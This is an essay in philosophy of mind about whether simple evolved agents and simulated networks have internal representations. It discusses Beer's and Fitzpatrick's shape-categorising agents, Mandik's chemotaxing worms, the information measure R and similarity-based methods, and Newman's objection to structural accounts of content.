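One of their animal examples is the gannet, a seabird that dives at up to 24 metres a second and has to fold its wings just before it hits the water. Once it folds them, it can no longer steer towards the fish, but if it waits too long, they break. It could time the fold using its image of the sea, which is simpler than using a three-dimensional model of the scene. As the gannet falls, this image spreads outwards from a central point. Dividing any spot's distance from that point by the speed at which the spot moves outwards gives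 roughly the time left before impact. For example, if a spot 10 degrees from the centre is moving outwards at 20 degrees a second, the gannet has about half a second left.

This is a good reason to doubt that the gannet needs a three-dimensional model, but not that some of its internal states have content. If a signal in its brain varied with this ratio and triggered the folding, it would be a strong candidate for representing the time left before impact. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, reports that defenders of representation often complain that their critics tend to attack complete models of the world and then draw conclusions about representation in general.

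Keijzer also retells the story of a toy robot, made by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, that meets the demands for a user and for possible error without containing anything intelligent. The robot moves on a table and rings a bell when it reaches the edge, though it can't detect edges. Its main wheels drive two small wheels that move a piece of sandpaper beneath its base. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table, and the position of the small wheels on it always matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel meets a ridge at the edge of the sandpaper, it closes a circuit and the bell rings.

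We can fill all four of Harvey's places here. The main wheels use the small wheels' position on the paper to represent the robot's position on the table to the alarm circuit. No part of the robot has to understand anything. The representation can also be wrong. If the main wheels slipped, the bell would ring in the wrong place. Millikan's theory treats the toad similarly, since the toad's prey-catching machinery uses the signal without having to interpret it.

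The designer's purpose determines what counts as an error in the sandpaper robot, and selection might do the same for an evolved robot. If someone shone a lamp into the circular room and the two-pixel robot settled in the wrong place, its network might enter the state it normally enters at the centre. According to several of the theories discussed for the toad, that state could be a misrepresentation. Cliff and Noble would have to reject those theories to maintain that such a robot cannot misrepresent anything.

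They admit that most of the researchers who analysed the evolved machines already doubted that representations were useful for explaining behaviour, and ask whether this might be why nobody found any. To settle the matter, they want an operational definition of representation, a procedure that an independent researcher could follow to establish whether a system uses representations. Until people agree on one, they say, it is unsound to argue either that evolved visual systems use structured representations or that they don't.

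### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* gives this debate a more detailed analysis to draw on. It examines a simulated agent that moves left and right along the floor while an object falls from above. The agent has to end up beneath circles and well away from diamonds. The circles are 30 units across, and the diamonds have 30-unit sides, so they are about 42.4 units wide from corner to corner.

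The agent's eye consists of seven rays that fan out over an angle of 30 degrees. When a ray meets an object, it sends a signal to a sensory unit, and the signal is stronger if the object is nearer. The seven sensory units feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and feed two motor units. The agent's speed and direction depend on the difference between the outputs of the motor units. The state *s* of each unit changes according to

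τᵢ d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = −*s*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *o*ⱼ + *I*ᵢ

where *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, *o*ⱼ is the output of unit *j*, which rises with its state from 0 towards 1, and *I*ᵢ is any input from a ray. If the inputs stayed constant, the unit's state would drift towards their sum, and the larger the time constant τᵢ, the slower the drift. A unit's state therefore depends partly on what happened a moment ago.

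Seven of fourteen evolutionary runs produced agents that scored above 90% on average. The best agent, which emerged after 80 generations, scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. It first centers the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent stops, but if it is a diamond, the agent moves away after one or two scans.

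Beer tested what the agent responds to by adding the diamond's corners to a circle one at a time. A corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at the agent made hardly any difference. Ellipses, wedges and horizontal lines of various widths produced much the same pattern. The agent was responding mainly to width, and it generally switched from catching to avoiding at about 33 units.

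To explain this behaviour, Beer calculated the speed and direction the agent would eventually settle into if the object stayed fixed at each point in its view. On the resulting map, the agent moves towards the object in some regions, moves away in others, and stops in a central one. The agent never quite reaches the speed on the map because its units take time to respond, so it overshoots and scans. A circle ends up in the central region just as the agent is losing speed. A wider object meets the rays at different points, which enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, so it leaves before it can settle.

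Beer found no circle detectors or corner detectors, and no combination of interneuron activity that stood for width. The interneurons were active at several points during trials with both shapes. When Beer switched the shape mid-fall, the agent seemed committed to catching at one moment and uncommitted soon afterwards, so there was no clear single moment of decision. When he held objects still, the agent centred a circle and avoided a diamond at a vertical distance of 75 units, but did the reverse at 50. In normal trials it never faces the situation at 50 units, because by then it has already caught the circle or moved away from the diamond.

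In Beer's view, the network by itself doesn't distinguish circles from diamonds. The distinction arises only when the network, the body and a falling object interact. The agent sometimes avoids a circle by mistake, but Beer compares this to a juggler's mistimed throw and doesn't call it a misrepresentation.

Beer also used his explanation to make successful predictions, such as that briefly cutting a particular connection between two interneurons during the last scan would make the agent avoid circles. This shows that he understands the mechanism, but a good mechanical explanation doesn't rule out representational content. We could describe every wheel in the sandpaper robot without mentioning the table, but we would need to mention the table to explain why the bell rings at the right time. The better evidence against a stored category is that Beer looked for activity that played the role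 of representing width and found none.

*Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick's paper for a course at MIT, describes evolving new agents for the same task. They also relied on width, but the one he analysed measured it more simply. He let one sensor at a time receive the signal for the wrong shape, and found that only two of the seven sensors mattered much for telling the shapes apart. The periods when these two sensors were active overlapped for a diamond but were separated by a gap for a circle. He could make the agent approach or flee by artificially changing the length of the gap.

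Fitzpatrick then nudged the activity of each interneuron at different times. Two were sensitive for a short period, when a nudge could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle. These look like good candidates for states that represent the object's shape, since they correlate with it and affect what the agent does. But they didn't play that role earlier or later, and a different pair mattered if the object fell on the other side. The activity of every interneuron correlated with width, so correlation didn't help identify the important ones. Fitzpatrick concludes that it makes more sense to speak of a point where the agent's behaviour branches than of a representation.

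The short duration and the change of units aren't decisive objections, because a word on a screen can represent something for a second and be shown by different pixels the next time. Fitzpatrick mentions in a footnote that another of his agents did have a neuron whose activity was high for diamonds and low for circles. He wouldn't count even this as showing that the agent uses a representation, because he can't find anything in the agent that satisfactorily counts as a user. His conclusion depends on Harvey's requirement as well as on his experiments, and someone who accepted Millikan's kind of user might reach the opposite conclusion about that neuron.

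### Worms that need a memory

A falling object stays in view while Beer's agent scans it, so the agent has less need for an internal state to stand in for something absent. Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, chose a task where the current input is not enough. They ask us to imagine walking in dense fog. We can tell how thick it is where we stand, but not in which direction it thins. We can still find our way out by remembering how thick it was a few steps ago: we keep going if it is thinner now and turn round if it is thicker.

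A worm with only one sensor has the same problem when it follows a chemical to its source. With two sensors far enough apart, wiring like robot A's would steer it in the right direction. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has two chemical sensors in its head and two in its tail. But it can find its way without the tail sensors, and the two in the head are too close together to detect a useful difference in concentration, so it seems to steer as though it had just one.

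Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery had already modelled this behaviour with a small network. They showed that its rate of turning could be written as

rate of turning = *b* + *z*₀*C* + *z*₁ d*C*/d*t* + *z*₂ d²*C*/d*t*² + …

where *C* is the concentration at the worm's head, *b* is a constant tendency to turn, and the *z*s are constants. When they kept only the first two terms, the simulated worm circled around its starting point. When they added the third, which depends on how fast the concentration is changing, it moved up the gradient. Mandik and colleagues object that the formula tells us what the network computes but not how. They suspected that feedback connections acted as a memory, because a signal that travels round a loop preserves a trace of earlier input.

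To test this, they simulated worms in a program called Framsticks. They designed the bodies and the layout of the connections by hand and evolved only the weights. One part of each network made the worm swim by sending a rhythmic signal to its muscles. A separate part steered it, using one sensor, three interneurons and one output unit. Fitness was the total distance a worm covered in its lifetime. Food prolonged its life, so the best strategy was to swim fast and find food.

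Mandik and colleagues compared three kinds of steering network by evolving four populations of simulated worms with each kind for 240 million steps of the program. The recurrent networks had a sensor and feedback connections. The feed-forward networks had a sensor but no feedback, so signals could travel only from input to output, and the blind networks had feedback but no sensor. The blind worms became fast swimmers but found food only by bumping into it. The feed-forward worms gained nothing from having a sensor. Only the recurrent worms swam up the gradient and stayed near the top, as real worms do, and so they lived longer.

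The comparison shows that neither sensing nor feedback was enough by itself. Mandik and colleagues conclude that the sensor's activity represents the present concentration and the feedback signal the past concentration. They assign these contents because the worm needs both pieces of information to tell whether the concentration is rising, and because each state varies with the quantity it is supposed to represent. They also argue that states can carry such information only if they are isomorphic to conditions in the environment.

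They add that we shouldn't attribute to a creature distinctions it can't make. The sensor's activity carries some information about both the past and the present, but a feed-forward network can't separate the two. It makes sense to assign "present concentration" to one state and "past concentration" to another only if the worm has a memory.

### Does the worm's memory represent anything?

Beer argues that any system with internal states can respond differently to the same input depending on what happened to it earlier. Nearly every physical system has internal states, and few people would call all of them representations. Keijzer suggests that internal states might guide behaviour over longer periods without representing anything, much as genes steer the development of a body by switching processes on and off without being a description of the finished animal. Keijzer reserves the word "representation"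 for parts of an internal model, such as the sandpaper, and says that an internal state doesn't qualify merely because it varies with something outside.

If Mandik and colleagues are right about how the worm's feedback signal works, it does more than switch a process on. The signal has to match the earlier concentration fairly well, or the comparison with the present one will be misleading. If it were too high, the worm would turn round while heading towards food. We would need to mention the match to explain why the worm succeeds, just as we need to mention the table to explain the sandpaper robot. That is a good reason to say the signal stands for something, even if the worm has no model of its surroundings.

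However, the experiment gives only indirect evidence for such a signal. It measured only the distances the worms covered, which show that feedback helped but not what any particular connection carried. A more direct test would raise the feedback signal artificially while a worm was swimming up the gradient. If the worm then behaved as though the concentration had just fallen, the signal would pass the kind of test that Fitzpatrick used on his agent's interneurons.

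In that test the signal could also be wrong, which raises a difficulty for the account by Mandik and colleagues. They identify a representation's content with the thing it represents, and hold that a state which seems to represent something non-existent has no content. A raised signal that corresponds to no earlier concentration would then seem to be empty rather than mistaken. They could avoid this by saying that each level of the signal stands for a level of concentration, whether or not the water had that concentration. A false signal would then be like a thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a room at 20. Morgan calls for richer conceptions of mental representation than "receptor" representation, which depends on reliable response, and "structural" representation, which depends on isomorphism.

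It is also unclear whether "past concentration" is the right content. Consider the simplest possible memory, a single unit whose state *m* follows the concentration with a delay:

τ d*m*/d*t* = −*m* + *C*

After it has been running for a while, *m* is an average of all the earlier concentrations, with recent ones counting for more. If the worm swims up a steady gradient, so that *C* rises by *k* every second, *m* settles at *C* − *k*τ, which is the concentration τ seconds earlier. So on a steady gradient, "the concentration τ seconds ago" and "the weighted average of past concentrations" have the same value, but they differ when the gradient gets steeper or the worm turns. The difference *C* − *m* equals *k*τ, so a worm could find the food by turning whenever this became negative, and we wouldn't have to choose between the two descriptions to explain how.

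The evolved networks are more complicated than this, and an experimenter could record their signals to find out which quantity each signal followed most closely. But all the candidates are combinations of concentration and time. Concentration is already a human category, and the simulated worm had little else to detect. The worm may show that an evolved state can have content, but it doesn't show what researchers should do when that content matches no human category.

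### What would a hard case look like?

A hard case would need an internal state that the controller has been shown to use, and that occurs in a range of situations for which people have no word or established measurement. The state would have to keep grouping things the same way in situations that selection never tested, because otherwise the grouping might be an accident of a few trials. There would also have to be some reason to say that the state can occur when it shouldn't.

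Beer's agent groups objects by width in a way that no ordinary word captures. It usually catches objects up to about 33 units wide and avoids slightly wider ones, but catches become more frequent again at around 40 units. Beer found another band of more frequent catches between about 48 and 54.5 units, and a gradual increase from about 59 units upwards.

His analysis explains where the bands come from. The agent crosses back and forth beneath the object as it scans. With a circle, it comes to rest at the fourth crossing. A wider object enlarges the region in which the agent can stop, so it may stop at the third crossing, then at the second, and finally, with very wide objects, at the first. Each band is a range of widths for which one of the crossings happens at the right moment. People can state this rule, but only by describing how the agent moves as well as how wide the object is. Similarly,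 the harm that heat does to skin depends partly on the body.

Selection doesn't settle whether catching an object 50 units wide is a mistake. The agent's ancestors met only circles 30 units wide and diamonds 42.4 units wide. On those objects, a rule of catching anything narrower than 33 units would have earned the same score as a rule of catching anything in one of the bands. Beer describes the extra catches between the two widths as mistakes, which is natural if the agent's category is supposed to be "circle" or "narrow thing". But the record of selection is complete in this case, and it gives no reason to prefer either of those categories to the bands. We can say that the agent responds to width rather than roundness because width is what affects its behaviour, but that doesn't help us choose between two rules that both concern width.

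Fitzpatrick's agent approaches objects between about 20 and 30 units wide and avoids all others, including those around 50 units wide that Beer's agent sometimes catches. Both agents evolved on the same task and respond the same way to the objects used in selection, so their categories have the same members among those objects but follow different rules.

Beer's agent has no internal state that represents the strange category. The bands describe the behavior of the whole agent, which also depends on where the object starts. For instance, the agent always catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because both of its sides receive the same signals and nothing makes it move to one side. If no internal state groups objects by these bands, then no state in the agent has the unfamiliar content.

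Another of Fitzpatrick's experiments may come closer. He tried to evolve agents that could distinguish circles from diamonds of the same width, with limited success. The best one moved to a set distance from the object by a set time, then drifted closer or further away according to small differences in its sensor readings. Those differences may not correspond to "round" and "pointed." To find out, an experimenter could vary the readings independently once the agent reached that distance, and plot which combinations sent it in each direction. The experimenter could then look for an interneuron whose activity divided the combinations in the same way, and alter that activity to see whether the agent changed course.

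## Can representation be measured without first naming what is represented?

Researchers who searched Beer's and Fitzpatrick's agents for representations looked for particular features, such as the width of the falling object. Such a search will probably miss a feature that a controller tracks but nobody has thought of. Two other methods might do better. One measures how much information a network's internal states hold about its surroundings, beyond what its sensors supply at that moment. The other compares the distances among a system's internal states with the distances among the things that cause them, or among the states of another system.

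### What a brain knows with its eyes closed

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, call the first measure *R* and define it as

*R* = *I*(*E*:*M*|*S*)

*E* is the state of the environment, *M* is the state of the network's hidden and output units, and *S* is the state of its sensors. *I* is the information, in bits, that *E* and *M* share, and the vertical bar means "given".

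Information here is a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a variable *X*, known as its entropy, is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each value *x*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The definition of *R* then amounts to

*R* = *H*(*E*|*S*) − *H*(*E*|*M*,*S*)

The first term is our uncertainty about the environment when we know only what the sensors register. The second is the uncertainty that remains when we also know the internal states. Suppose a block is equally likely to be on an agent's left or right and the sensors register nothing, so our uncertainty is 1 bit. If an internal unit has kept a perfect record of the block's side, reading it removes that uncertainty, and *R* is 1 bit. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2018), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost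 Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, mention a popular description of *R* as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed".

The condition on the sensors excludes cases like a digital camera taking a picture. The pattern in the camera matches the scene in great detail, but the sensor completely determines that pattern, so the pattern carries no information about the scene that the sensor doesn't, and *R* is 0. If someone then puts the lens cap on, the stored picture still carries information about the scene but the sensor no longer does, so *R* is positive. Marstaller and colleagues hold that what a system represents depends on its goals, and a camera has none, but their formula has no term for goals and so doesn't exclude the camera with its cap on.

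*R* also doesn't measure whether an agent uses what it represents. Schossau and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might represent an approaching threat and do nothing about it. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) are among those who say that a system must use information to represent it. By their standard, a positive *R* identifies only a candidate for representation.

Marstaller and colleagues also say that representations in their sense can misrepresent, but *R* doesn't identify the mistakes. Suppose a unit is on 90% of the time when the block is on the left and 10% of the time when it is on the right. With the sensors dark, *R* is about 0.53 bits. It would be the same if the percentages were swapped, because we could predict the block's side from the unit equally well. The recordings used to calculate *R* show which value usually goes with which side. But we need a further reason to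 call the remaining 10% mistakes, just as we did when a horse on a dark evening set off the state that dogs normally cause.

### Agents that catch blocks

Marstaller and colleagues adapted Beer's falling-object experiment to test whether *R* rises as agents get better at a task. The agent moves along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. A block falls diagonally, one square down and one square sideways at each step. The agent has to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four upward-facing sensors, with a blind gap of two squares in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns reveal the block's width, and no single pattern reveals which way the block is moving. The agent therefore needs memory to combine readings from at least two moments.

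Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor units, two output units and ten hidden units. One was an artificial neural network with weighted connections. The other, which they call a Markov brain, has units that are either on or off, connected by logic gates. For example, a gate could switch one unit on whenever exactly one of two others is on. Evolution could change which units were connected as well as the weights or the gates. They did 200 runs for each kind of network, each with a population of 100 and lasting 10,000 generations. Fitness was the proportion of correct decisions over all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction.

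On average, *R* rose with fitness in both kinds of network, and it rose further in the Markov brains. The Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural network got 77 of 80 decisions right. The Markov brains' movements also came to depend less on the latest sensor readings and more on other influences, which suggests that the internal states were guiding behaviour.

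The two kinds of network differed more when Marstaller and colleagues compared the runs with one another at the end of evolution. Markov brains with higher *R* tended to be fitter, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that neural networks form memories less easily because their units can only add up inputs and pass the sum through a fixed curve.

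The way they calculated *R* may also be partly responsible. Hidden units in the neural networks varied continuously from −1 to 1, but the calculation turned every negative value into 0 and every other value into 1. A unit that was 0.3 for small blocks and 0.9 for large ones would distinguish them perfectly, yet both values would become 1. Marstaller and colleagues argue that rounding doesn't bias *R*, but their argument applies to rounding in very small steps. Splitting the values at zero can only lower *R* or leave it unchanged, so the neural networks may have represented more than the figures suggest.

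### Which properties did the agents represent?

To calculate *R*, someone has to decide what counts as a state of the environment. The world of the blocks has 1,600 possible states, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four yes-or-no properties: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right of the agent, whether it is small or large, and whether it is moving left or right. They admit that this choice reveals their own bias about what matters. Whether a sensor is active can't contribute to *R* at the same moment, because the sensor readings already determine it. The other three are what a person would want to know to play the game.

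Marstaller and colleagues then calculated *R* separately for each property and each unit. In one Markov brain with a perfect score, some units mainly carried information about one property, while others carried it about several. These roles changed over the generations. A pair of units could also hold more information about a property than the two units held separately.

They had already worked out the complete logic of this network. For instance, unit 6 is on at the next step if unit 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or unit 6 is on. So a block passing over sensor 0 can switch unit 6 on, and unit 6 then stays on until unit 4 comes on. This rule describes a small memory exactly but doesn't specify what the memory is about. *R* helps by connecting the units to the block, but only through the properties on the list.

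The result also depends on when the environment's state is measured. In both kinds of network, the internal states shared more information with the environment one step earlier than with the present environment. The amount rose again at two steps back and fell at three. Marstaller and colleagues connect this with the two steps an agent needs to see which way a block is moving. "The block was on the left two steps ago" may therefore describe a state better than "the block is on the left". But *R* was positive for both, and choosing the one with the higher value would require an argument that a state represents whatever it shares the most information with. The simulated worm's memory posed a similar choice between two descriptions of past concentration.

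### Concentrated and spread-out representations

In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) compared how different networks distribute their information. They evolved three kinds on a similar task: Markov brains, recurrent neural networks, and long short-term memory networks, which have additional internal states that carry information from one step to the next. Out of 400 runs for each kind, perfect agents emerged in 154 with Markov brains, 130 with recurrent networks and 64 with long short-term memory networks. The main comparison uses only these agents.

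For each agent, Hintze and colleagues tabulated how much information each of ten internal units had about the block's size, direction and position. To measure how much each unit mixed these properties, they took the smaller of the two amounts for every pair of properties and added up the results. If a unit has 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about position, its score is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A unit with information about only one property scores 0. They also applied the same calculation to pairs of units to measure how widely each property was spread across the network.

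On both measures, representations were most concentrated in the Markov brains and most spread out in the recurrent networks. A single unit that mixes size, direction and position might seem to represent something unfamiliar, even though the network as a whole represents those three familiar properties. Before we decide that a state matches no human category, we need to know how much of the network carries the representation.

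Hintze and colleagues also found that the kinds of network with more spread-out representations coped less well when some sensor readings were replaced with random ones. They suggest that spreading makes a network vulnerable to noise. But they fitted the line relating the two to the averages of just three kinds of network, which also differ in other ways. In a recurrent network, every sensor connects to every unit in the next layer, whereas a faulty sensor in a Markov brain directly affects only the units its gates reach. A faulty sensor might therefore do more damage in a recurrent network because of its connections, regardless of how the network represented the block.

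### A category that is not on the list

*R* can be 0 for every property on a list even though the agent represents something about those properties. Suppose the sensors register nothing, so *S* is constant. Let *e*₁ be 0 for a small block and 1 for a large one, and let *e*₂ be 0 for a block moving left and 1 for a block moving right. All four combinations are equally likely. One internal unit, *M*, is on if *e*₁ and *e*₂ differ and off if they are the same.

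| Size (*e*₁) | Direction (*e*₂) | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| small (0) | left (0) | off |
| small (0) | right (1) | on |
| large (1) | left (0) | on |
| large (1) | right (1) | off |

If we learn that *M* is on, the block is still equally likely to be small or large. The same is true if *M* is off, so *R* for size is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. *R* for direction is also 0. But we start with 2 bits of uncertainty about the pair, and learning the state of *M* leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, so *R* for the pair is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

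An agent might well find this category useful, because going right generally helps it catch a small block moving right and also takes it away from a large block moving left. English has no word for "small and moving right, or large and moving left", and a researcher who tested size and direction one at a time would conclude that *M* carried no information about the block.

The overall *R* of Marstaller and colleagues combines all their properties, so it would include this bit, but it wouldn't identify the category. *R* for the pair would also be 1 bit if *M* recorded only size. Here we can identify the category by elimination. A unit that divides four equally likely combinations into two equal groups must do so by size, by direction or by whether *e*₁ and *e*₂ match. *R* is 0 for size and for direction, which leaves the match. With four independent yes-or-no properties, there are 16 combinations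 and 6,435 ways to divide them into two equal groups, and only four of those ways correspond to a single property.

Researchers can still find the category if they tabulate the state of *M* against every combination, as we did above. They don't need to have thought of the category beforehand, but they must have recorded the properties that make it up. If *M* depended on something else, such as how far the block still had to fall, their table might show nothing.

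Using the most detailed description of the environment available can't lower *R*, but it makes too much internal activity count as information about the world. Suppose *E* distinguished every moment of all 80 trials, and a deterministic agent began each trial in the same state. *E* would then determine *M* completely, so every difference in internal activity that the sensors didn't account for would count. Even a unit that switched on and off at alternate steps would count, because its state would indicate whether the block's height was an odd or an even number of squares. With a coarse description, researchers risk missing a category, but with a very fine one they can't separate what the agent represents from what merely goes on inside it unless they have evidence of which internal states the agent uses.

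A similar problem arises with the vehicles. Two units might record a block's size by whether their states match, and then neither unit alone would carry any information about size. Hintze and colleagues' tables would miss this because they treat units one at a time. One of the original networks has ten hidden units, which form 1,023 possible groups. Checking every group is feasible at that size, but the number of groups roughly doubles with each extra unit.

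### Comparing distances instead of labels

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that a state's content depends on its position among a network's other states. If a network has three hidden units, we can treat their activities as coordinates, so each pattern of activity is a point in three-dimensional space. Nearby points represent similar things. This fits several findings about people. For example, they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. We also don't have to say what any single unit stands for.

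In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two concepts can occupy similar positions only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. To compare my concept of a dog with yours, we would first have to establish that our dimensions mean the same thing, which is the problem we wanted to solve.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, reply that we can compare the distances between points and ignore the dimensions. They present the same stimuli to two networks, measure the distance between every pair of points within each network, and correlate the two sets of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, and the result doesn't change if we rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly rescale either space.

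Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that classified 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each sample consisted of 12 readings of light at different wavelengths. They trained five networks on each of four kinds of input: the readings as decimals, the readings as binary numbers, a code that spread each reading over five units, and only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. Networks with the same kind of input had correlations above 0.87 between their hidden layers. Correlations between networks with different kinds of input were also above 0.8, except those involving networks that received the list numbers, which were somewhat lower. The binary and decimal inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6, so the networks had become more alike than their inputs were.

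This is a good answer to the claim that two such spaces cannot be compared. But Laakso and Cottrell trained every network to produce the same five colour names, and such training can bring samples with the same name closer together. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the human categories they supplied.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare a model with a brain, because nobody knows which unit in the model corresponds to which cell. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a method that avoids it. Researchers compare the responses to every pair of stimuli and enter the differences in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (MRC CBU, *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*). They can then compare a brain region's matrix with a model's without matching cells to units.

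A matrix can reveal a grouping that nobody thought to look for. In the example with *M*, the difference in response is 0 between a small block moving left and a large one moving right, and between a small block moving right and a large one moving left. It is 1 for every other pair. The researcher would see which blocks went together and could look for the reason afterwards.

The stimuli still limit what the matrix can show. If every red shape in an experiment is a circle and every green shape is a square, a system that responds only to colour and one that responds only to shape can have identical matrices. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism may explain why comparisons of primate vision with artificial networks have produced contradictory findings. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, add that comparing dissimilarities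 pair by pair can't capture the overall shape of a space, so they use tools from topology. Researchers have also developed many rival measures of similarity and, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes, are still asking what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

### Is similar content enough?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that even a good measure of similarity wouldn't replace a theory of content. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. If we knew only that a state's content was similar to "dead", we wouldn't know when the state was correct. Things also have to be similar in some respect. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, but an animal's survival can depend on the difference.

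A correlation of 0.87 between two networks doesn't tell us whether they draw the line between blue and purple in the same place. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive correctness conditions from a correlation. It is less of a problem for a researcher who uses distances to find where a system's grouping differs from ours, and then tests cases near the boundary.

### Does information require a matching structure?

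Mandik and colleagues give a reason to expect internal states and the environment to share a structure. By a structure they mean a set of things and the relations among them, such as temperatures and the relation "hotter than". Their simulated worms could follow a chemical only because their internal states carried information about its concentration. Mandik and colleagues argue that if one level of activity carries information about one concentration, a slightly higher level can carry information about a slightly higher concentration. If so, the levels of activity match the concentrations one to one and in the same order, which makes the two isomorphic.

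The isomorphism requirement has to exclude codes that preserve only identity. The numbers on footballers' shirts are one such code. Each player has a different number, but a higher number doesn't mean a taller or heavier player. If preserving identity were enough, every one-to-one code would be an isomorphism, and a claim of isomorphism would be trivial.

Mandik and colleagues' claim about order is plausible for simple evolved creatures, but information doesn't require order. In the binary code that Laakso and Cottrell used, the neighbouring numbers 127 and 128 are written as 01111111 and 10000000, which differ in all eight digits. The code still loses no information, and networks learned to classify colours from it. Mandik and colleagues could answer that Laakso and Cottrell designed this code, and that evolution or learning would be unlikely to produce one without using some natural ordering.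 The cold receptors in human skin are a harder case for them, because one receptor can fire at the same steady rate at two temperatures. However, the combined activity of several kinds of receptor might match temperature one to one.

Critics have suggested replacing isomorphism with homomorphism, a looser relation in which several things on one side can correspond to one thing on the other. Mandik and colleagues reject this because one height of mercury would then represent several temperatures. They prefer to divide both the creature's states and the environment's states into regions that match one to one, so that we never attribute distinctions the creature can't make. But if we can choose the regions to make them match, the match isn't evidence of anything. A match is more informative if we fix the regions first, for example by testing which concentrations the worm can tell apart.

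### Three states that fit in either order

Even a perfect match between structures can fail to determine what the states represent. Suppose a worm has three internal states, with activity levels 1, 2 and 3, and the water has three equally spaced concentrations, low, medium and high. Matching 1 with low, 2 with medium and 3 with high preserves every distance, because neighbours are one unit apart and the outer two are two units apart in both sets. But matching 1 with high, 2 with medium and 3 with low also preserves every distance. The distances alone therefore don't determine whether level 3 represents a high or a low concentration, even though a worm that confused the two would swim away from its food.

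Laakso and Cottrell avoid this by labelling each point with the stimulus that produced it. If activity rises with concentration in one network and falls in another, the distances between points correlate perfectly, but the labels still show which state in each network goes with a high concentration. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) presents an algorithm that matches concepts between two systems by using the relations within each. Such a method is attractive when we have no labels, but if a system is symmetrical, its internal relations fit more than one match equally well.

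Unequal spacing would remove this ambiguity. If the activity levels were 1, 2 and 4, and the concentrations had the same spacing, only one order would preserve the distances. But three temperatures or three lengths with that spacing would fit too.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world, not what the things in it are like in themselves. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough members has relations that fit any given structure.

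We can see why from the worm's three states. Level 3 is more active than levels 2 and 1, and level 2 is more active than level 1. We can invent a relation that the Moon has to a teapot and to the city of Lima, that the teapot has to Lima, and that holds in no other case. The three objects now have the same structure as the worm's states, so if a matching structure were enough for representation, the worm's states would represent these objects. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) uses an argument of this kind against claims of structural representation. The argument depends on the assumption that a relation is nothing more than the set of pairs it holds between, and that every such set counts as a relation.

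Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, which amounts to knowing how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, knowledge he regards as far from trivial. A dissimilarity matrix is closer to the second kind, since researchers specify how they measure the difference between two responses, and the measurements could have come out differently.

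Bueno and Meier propose to avoid the objection by counting only real physical relations that people can experience, an idea they take from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. This would include "more concentrated than" and exclude the invented relation between the Moon and the teapot. Requiring that people can experience the relation is awkward for unfamiliar contents, because an animal or a network might track some relation that we can't perceive. A safer requirement would be that the relation makes a causal difference to the system, whether or not anyone can experience it.

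### What causes the state, and what it is for

Causal links exclude the teapot, which has no effect on the worm. They also settle the order of the three states. If high concentrations cause level 3 and low ones cause level 1, the reversed match is wrong, even though it preserves the distances. Experimenters can confirm this by producing level 3 artificially and checking whether the worm behaves as it does in concentrated water.

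Mamak and Miłkowski describe how a system could use several matching structures together to compare information from different channels and detect when they disagree. They think this helps to establish the conditions under which the system's representations are correct. For instance, an animal might track its position both by landmarks and by counting its steps. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the animal can respond to the conflict without an outside observer pointing it out. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because both might be wrong in the same way.

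But causes and use still leave more than one candidate for what the worm's internal states represent. As the worm approaches its food, the concentration in the water rises and more molecules bind to its sensor. Concentration, binding and distance to the food all change together, are part of the process that keeps the worm alive, and would match the internal states about equally well. We can separate them only by experiments that change one without the others, or by a theory such as Millikan's or Neander's that favours one stage of the process.

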